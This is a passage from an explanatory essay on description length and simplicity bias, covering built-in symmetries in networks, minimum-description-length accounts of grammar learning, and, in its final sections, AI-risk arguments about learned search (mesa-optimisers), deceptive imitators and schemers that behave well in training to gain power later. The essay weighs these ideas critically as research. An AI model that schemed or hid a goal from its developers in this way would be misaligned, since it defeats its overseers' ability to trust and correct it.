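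The same table contains some of the better evidence for built-in constraints. GoogLeNet beats ViT by 22 and 27 points on the small datasets, and the obvious difference is that its design contains assumptions about images. Some of the gap may come from how Goldblum and colleagues trained the transformers, since the much smaller Tiny-ViT reached about 87% on CIFAR-10 in the rounding experiments by Bakhtiarifard and colleagues, though that is still below GoogLeNet. On ImageNet, ViT beats GoogLeNet, as we would expect if plentiful data can replace the assumptions.

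### What a symmetry is worth

A constraint that takes very few bits can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. For example, addition modulo 113 gives the same answer for (a, b) as for (b, a). A developer can build this in by sorting the two inputs, which takes a few characters of code. The answer for each training pair (a, b) then also applies to (b, a), so a training set containing 30% of the pairs covers about 51% of the table before any training.

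In physics and chemistry the savings can be much larger. Rotating an isolated molecule or renumbering its identical atoms doesn't change its energy. Ten identical atoms can be numbered in about 3.6 million orders. A learner that treated these orders as unrelated would need examples of each, whereas a network designed to ignore order needs examples of only one. Real networks without this constraint do far better than the worst case because they generalise from some orders to others, but learning to do so requires data or computation.

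Developers can build the constraint into the network or teach it by training on randomly rotated or renumbered copies of each molecule. The copies require no new measurements, but the network has to process them and use some of its capacity to treat them alike. A laboratory with few measurements, each taking days, will usually want the constraint built in. A developer with millions of fast simulations may prefer a standard network that already runs efficiently on their hardware.

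The symmetries of an isolated molecule are exact, so building them in can't exclude the right answer. Many other constraints are only approximately true. For example, a network whose output stays the same under any rotation can't distinguish a 6 from a 9. Goldblum and colleagues cite a finding that trained transformers can satisfy a symmetry more closely than networks designed to have it. A network designed to have a symmetry may lose it in practice through details such as how it shrinks an image between layers.

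In the break-even formula, a good constraint makes s small, sometimes so small that a general model never breaks even on that task. But the constraint doesn't help with unrelated tasks, whereas a general learner's description length is shared across all of them, including tasks for which nobody knows a useful constraint.

### Innate grammar or a general learner

Linguists have argued about a similar choice for decades. Children learn their language mostly from hearing it, and many linguists think this is possible only because people are born with a Universal Grammar that restricts which languages they can acquire. Many cognitive scientists think a general learning ability could be enough.

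Contractions are a standard example. English speakers say "He's taller than she is" but not "He is taller than she's". A child who thinks "is" can always be contracted will never hear a sentence that contradicts this, because the rule permits everything adults say and more. Without corrections, it seems the child could never discover the exception.

Under minimum description length (MDL), a child could learn a grammatical restriction without being told which sentences are wrong. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013) explain in *Language Learning From Positive Evidence, Reconsidered* that a rule that permits too much wastes probability on sentences nobody says, so the sentences people do say take more bits to encode. Suppose a restriction on contractions adds 100 bits to the grammar. If the looser grammar expects a contraction 30% of the time in places where adults never use one, each such place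 takes log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.7), or 0.51, extra bits. After 195 occurrences, the restriction has saved more bits than it added. At 20 occurrences a year, that takes nearly ten years.

This is the same calculation as for the general model, a fixed added length divided by the length saved per use. Hsu and colleagues applied it to real text for many English restrictions, and their estimates range from a few months of exposure to more than a lifetime. In an online study of 15 constructions with 200 native speakers, people distinguished the right form from the wrong one more clearly when the restriction was easier to learn by this measure, with a correlation of 0.67. But the researchers used adult speech and writing in place of what children hear, and the length of a rule depends on how they chose to write the grammar.

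They also describe an ideal learner based on the Solomonoff prior. Its total expected squared error is at most 0.35 times the number of bits in the shortest program for the language. If that program had a million bits, the limit would be about 350,000, which is too loose to guarantee that childhood is long enough to learn the language.

Katzir (2014), in *A cognitively plausible model for grammar induction*, thinks that both camps are partly right. The best evidence for innate restrictions holds whether or not children could learn the rules. In experiments, people learn some sound patterns much more easily than others that are just as noticeable and common in what they hear. No known language has a single word for "not all", although it would often be useful, and none lets speakers ask "Which lady did you see Max and at the party?" These gaps are more surprising the better people are at learning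 in general.

His solution is to treat Universal Grammar as the language in which the learner writes its hypotheses. Any explicit theory of Universal Grammar says which grammars are possible, how a speaker stores one, and how the speaker uses it to analyse sentences. A child who can store two grammars and compare the total space each needs, including the sentences encoded with it, is already an MDL learner. The code is innate, and the child chooses between grammars by the general principle of minimising total length. In Kolmogorov complexity terms, the linguists' theories differ in their choice of machine.

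A rich innate grammar also shortens the description of each language. In one family of theories, languages differ only in a list of yes-or-no settings. With 30 settings, a child needs 30 bits to pick one of about a billion languages, but the innate grammar that gives those bits their meaning might be long. If only one child learned one language, the short description would hardly make up for a long grammar. But the grammar evolved once and every child inherits it, so its length needs to be counted only once for all of them.

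Whether children minimise description length is still unclear. Katzir cites experiments in which concepts with longer descriptions were harder to learn, and others in which different factors mattered. One alternative he describes is that learners use small specialised mechanisms, such as one that Ansgar Endress and colleagues proposed for noticing that two items are the same. A learner made of such mechanisms could find one pattern easier than another even if their descriptions were equally short.

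### Search as a compressed set of rules

The same trade-off can arise inside a single trained network, which can store either a separate rule for each situation or a general method for working out what to do. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) argues that pressure towards short descriptions favours the general method, which in the paper's main examples is a search through possible actions for one that scores well on some objective. The paper calls a network that has learned to search in this way a mesa-optimiser.

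Its simplest example is a network that has to find its way through one long maze. Listing the route as 5,000 left and right turns takes 5,000 bits, while a program that can search any maze might take 2,000. If training selects for short programs, it could produce a network that solves every maze even though it has seen only one.

The paper also has a toy model. Let P be the amount of selection that training can do, measured in bits, and let N be the number of different situations, each of which needs its own behaviour. Building a search that contributes x bits of selection whenever the network runs takes f(x) bits of training. Training spreads the rest over all the situations, so each one gets a total of

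$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

If a model must handle N situations, one more bit of search is worth adding as long as it takes fewer than N bits of training. If it takes 50 bits, search is worth adding when there are more than 50 situations. This is again a break-even calculation, with search as the general model. The paper suggests that developers could make learned search less likely by training many systems on narrow tasks instead of one system on everything.

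The model leaves out running time. Search takes longer than looking up a rule, so a limit on computation favours stored rules. The paper conjectures that the smallest circuit for a task is never a mesa-optimiser. Ordinary feed-forward networks are closer to such circuits than to short programs.

Training also has to be able to find the search algorithm. It changes the weights in small steps, and a partly formed search algorithm may be no better than none, so training can fail to reach the short solution even if that solution scores best. Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment ran into this problem. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* also discusses it, but the paper's argument is theoretical and includes no example of a trained network that had become a mesa-optimiser.

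### Is intelligence short and goodness long?

Some people who worry about advanced AI extend the argument to intelligence itself. They say the core of intelligence is to consider the possible actions and take those that do best by some standard, which can be stated in a few lines. Human values, in their view, consist of many conflicting drives that nobody could write down in a few pages. If training is less likely to find things that take longer to describe, it will produce a capable system more easily than a good one.

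The search algorithm, which takes only a few lines, is the part that contributes least to intelligence. Minimax, for example, is useless for chess in practice without something like AlphaZero's learned knowledge. Searching through actions in the real world requires a model of the world, which is probably much longer than the search code. That model would also have to predict what people do, so a description of their values could be short given the model, much as Barnett argues for language models.

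A longer description isn't always harder for the training procedure to learn, as the argument assumes it is. Training can easily pick up a long set of facts if they appear often in the data. It can also be very hard to find a program that is short.

### Counting the bits of a hidden motive

Several arguments about AI risk depend on conditional lengths of this kind. For example, a network trained to imitate people could be a plain imitator, which uses the part of its world model that predicts what a person would say and outputs the prediction. It could also be a deceptive system, which has a long-term goal of its own and imitates people only because this serves the goal. Both get the same training score, so if training favours short programs, the shorter one is more likely.

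Suppose the world model is a library of functions, and functions that the program uses more often get shorter names, as in an entropy code. A call that combines four 15-bit names takes 60 bits. If each extra bit halves a program's probability, a program that is 20 bits shorter than another is about a million times as likely.

A researcher who compared several candidates this way found that plain, short-sighted imitators were usually shorter than deceptive ones. But one of the two best imitators only predicted what the training set would contain and would behave very badly in some new situations. The researcher was also confident that current networks don't meet the comparison's assumptions, which include a clean separation between the world model and the program that uses it.

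Even if we accept the assumptions, the lengths are sensitive to what people happen to have written about. If the training text often refers to the four-part procedure by a single name, the world model will contain an entry for it. Picking one entry out of a trillion takes 40 bits, so the procedure becomes 20 bits shorter and a million times as likely.

Carlsmith examines the opposite claim, that simplicity favours schemers. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training because it wants to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give it that motive, so training could pick whichever of these goals is shortest to describe. A model that wants what its developers intended needs one particular goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* makes a similar point about objectives that match the intended one only on the training data. There are more of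 them, so some are probably simpler.

His first doubt is about the kind of simplicity involved. The length of a network's algorithm when written in a language such as Python is different from the number of weights the network uses to run it. He finds it easier to see why training would make the algorithm use fewer weights than why it would make the Python program shorter, because every weight that one part of the network doesn't need can improve another part.

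He then estimates how much a simpler goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million weights, so leaving one out would save a millionth of the model. But a schemer still needs the concept of honesty, because it has to understand what its developers want in order to pretend. It can save weights only in specifying which concept its goal refers to. Even with 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick an average one. At one weight per bit, the schemer saves at most about 50 weights out of a trillion.

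How much a difference of 50 matters depends on how training favors simplicity. If simplicity matters because it frees up weights, 50 weights are negligible. If each extra bit halves a program's probability, 50 bits make the shorter goal about 10<sup>15</sup> times as likely. The parity experiment is some evidence against such a steep preference, at least for shorter programs, since training did not find a far shorter description that was available. But the experiment used a small network on an artificial task, and a preference among goals could work differently.

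Carlsmith points out that if training strongly favoured the shortest goal, and the path it took didn't matter, a schemer should end up with about the simplest long-term goal there is. That goal might be to maximise the amount of hydrogen, even if the model had been trained entirely on collecting gold coins. He is sceptical of this prediction, and most accounts of scheming instead describe goals that developed from something the model encountered in training.
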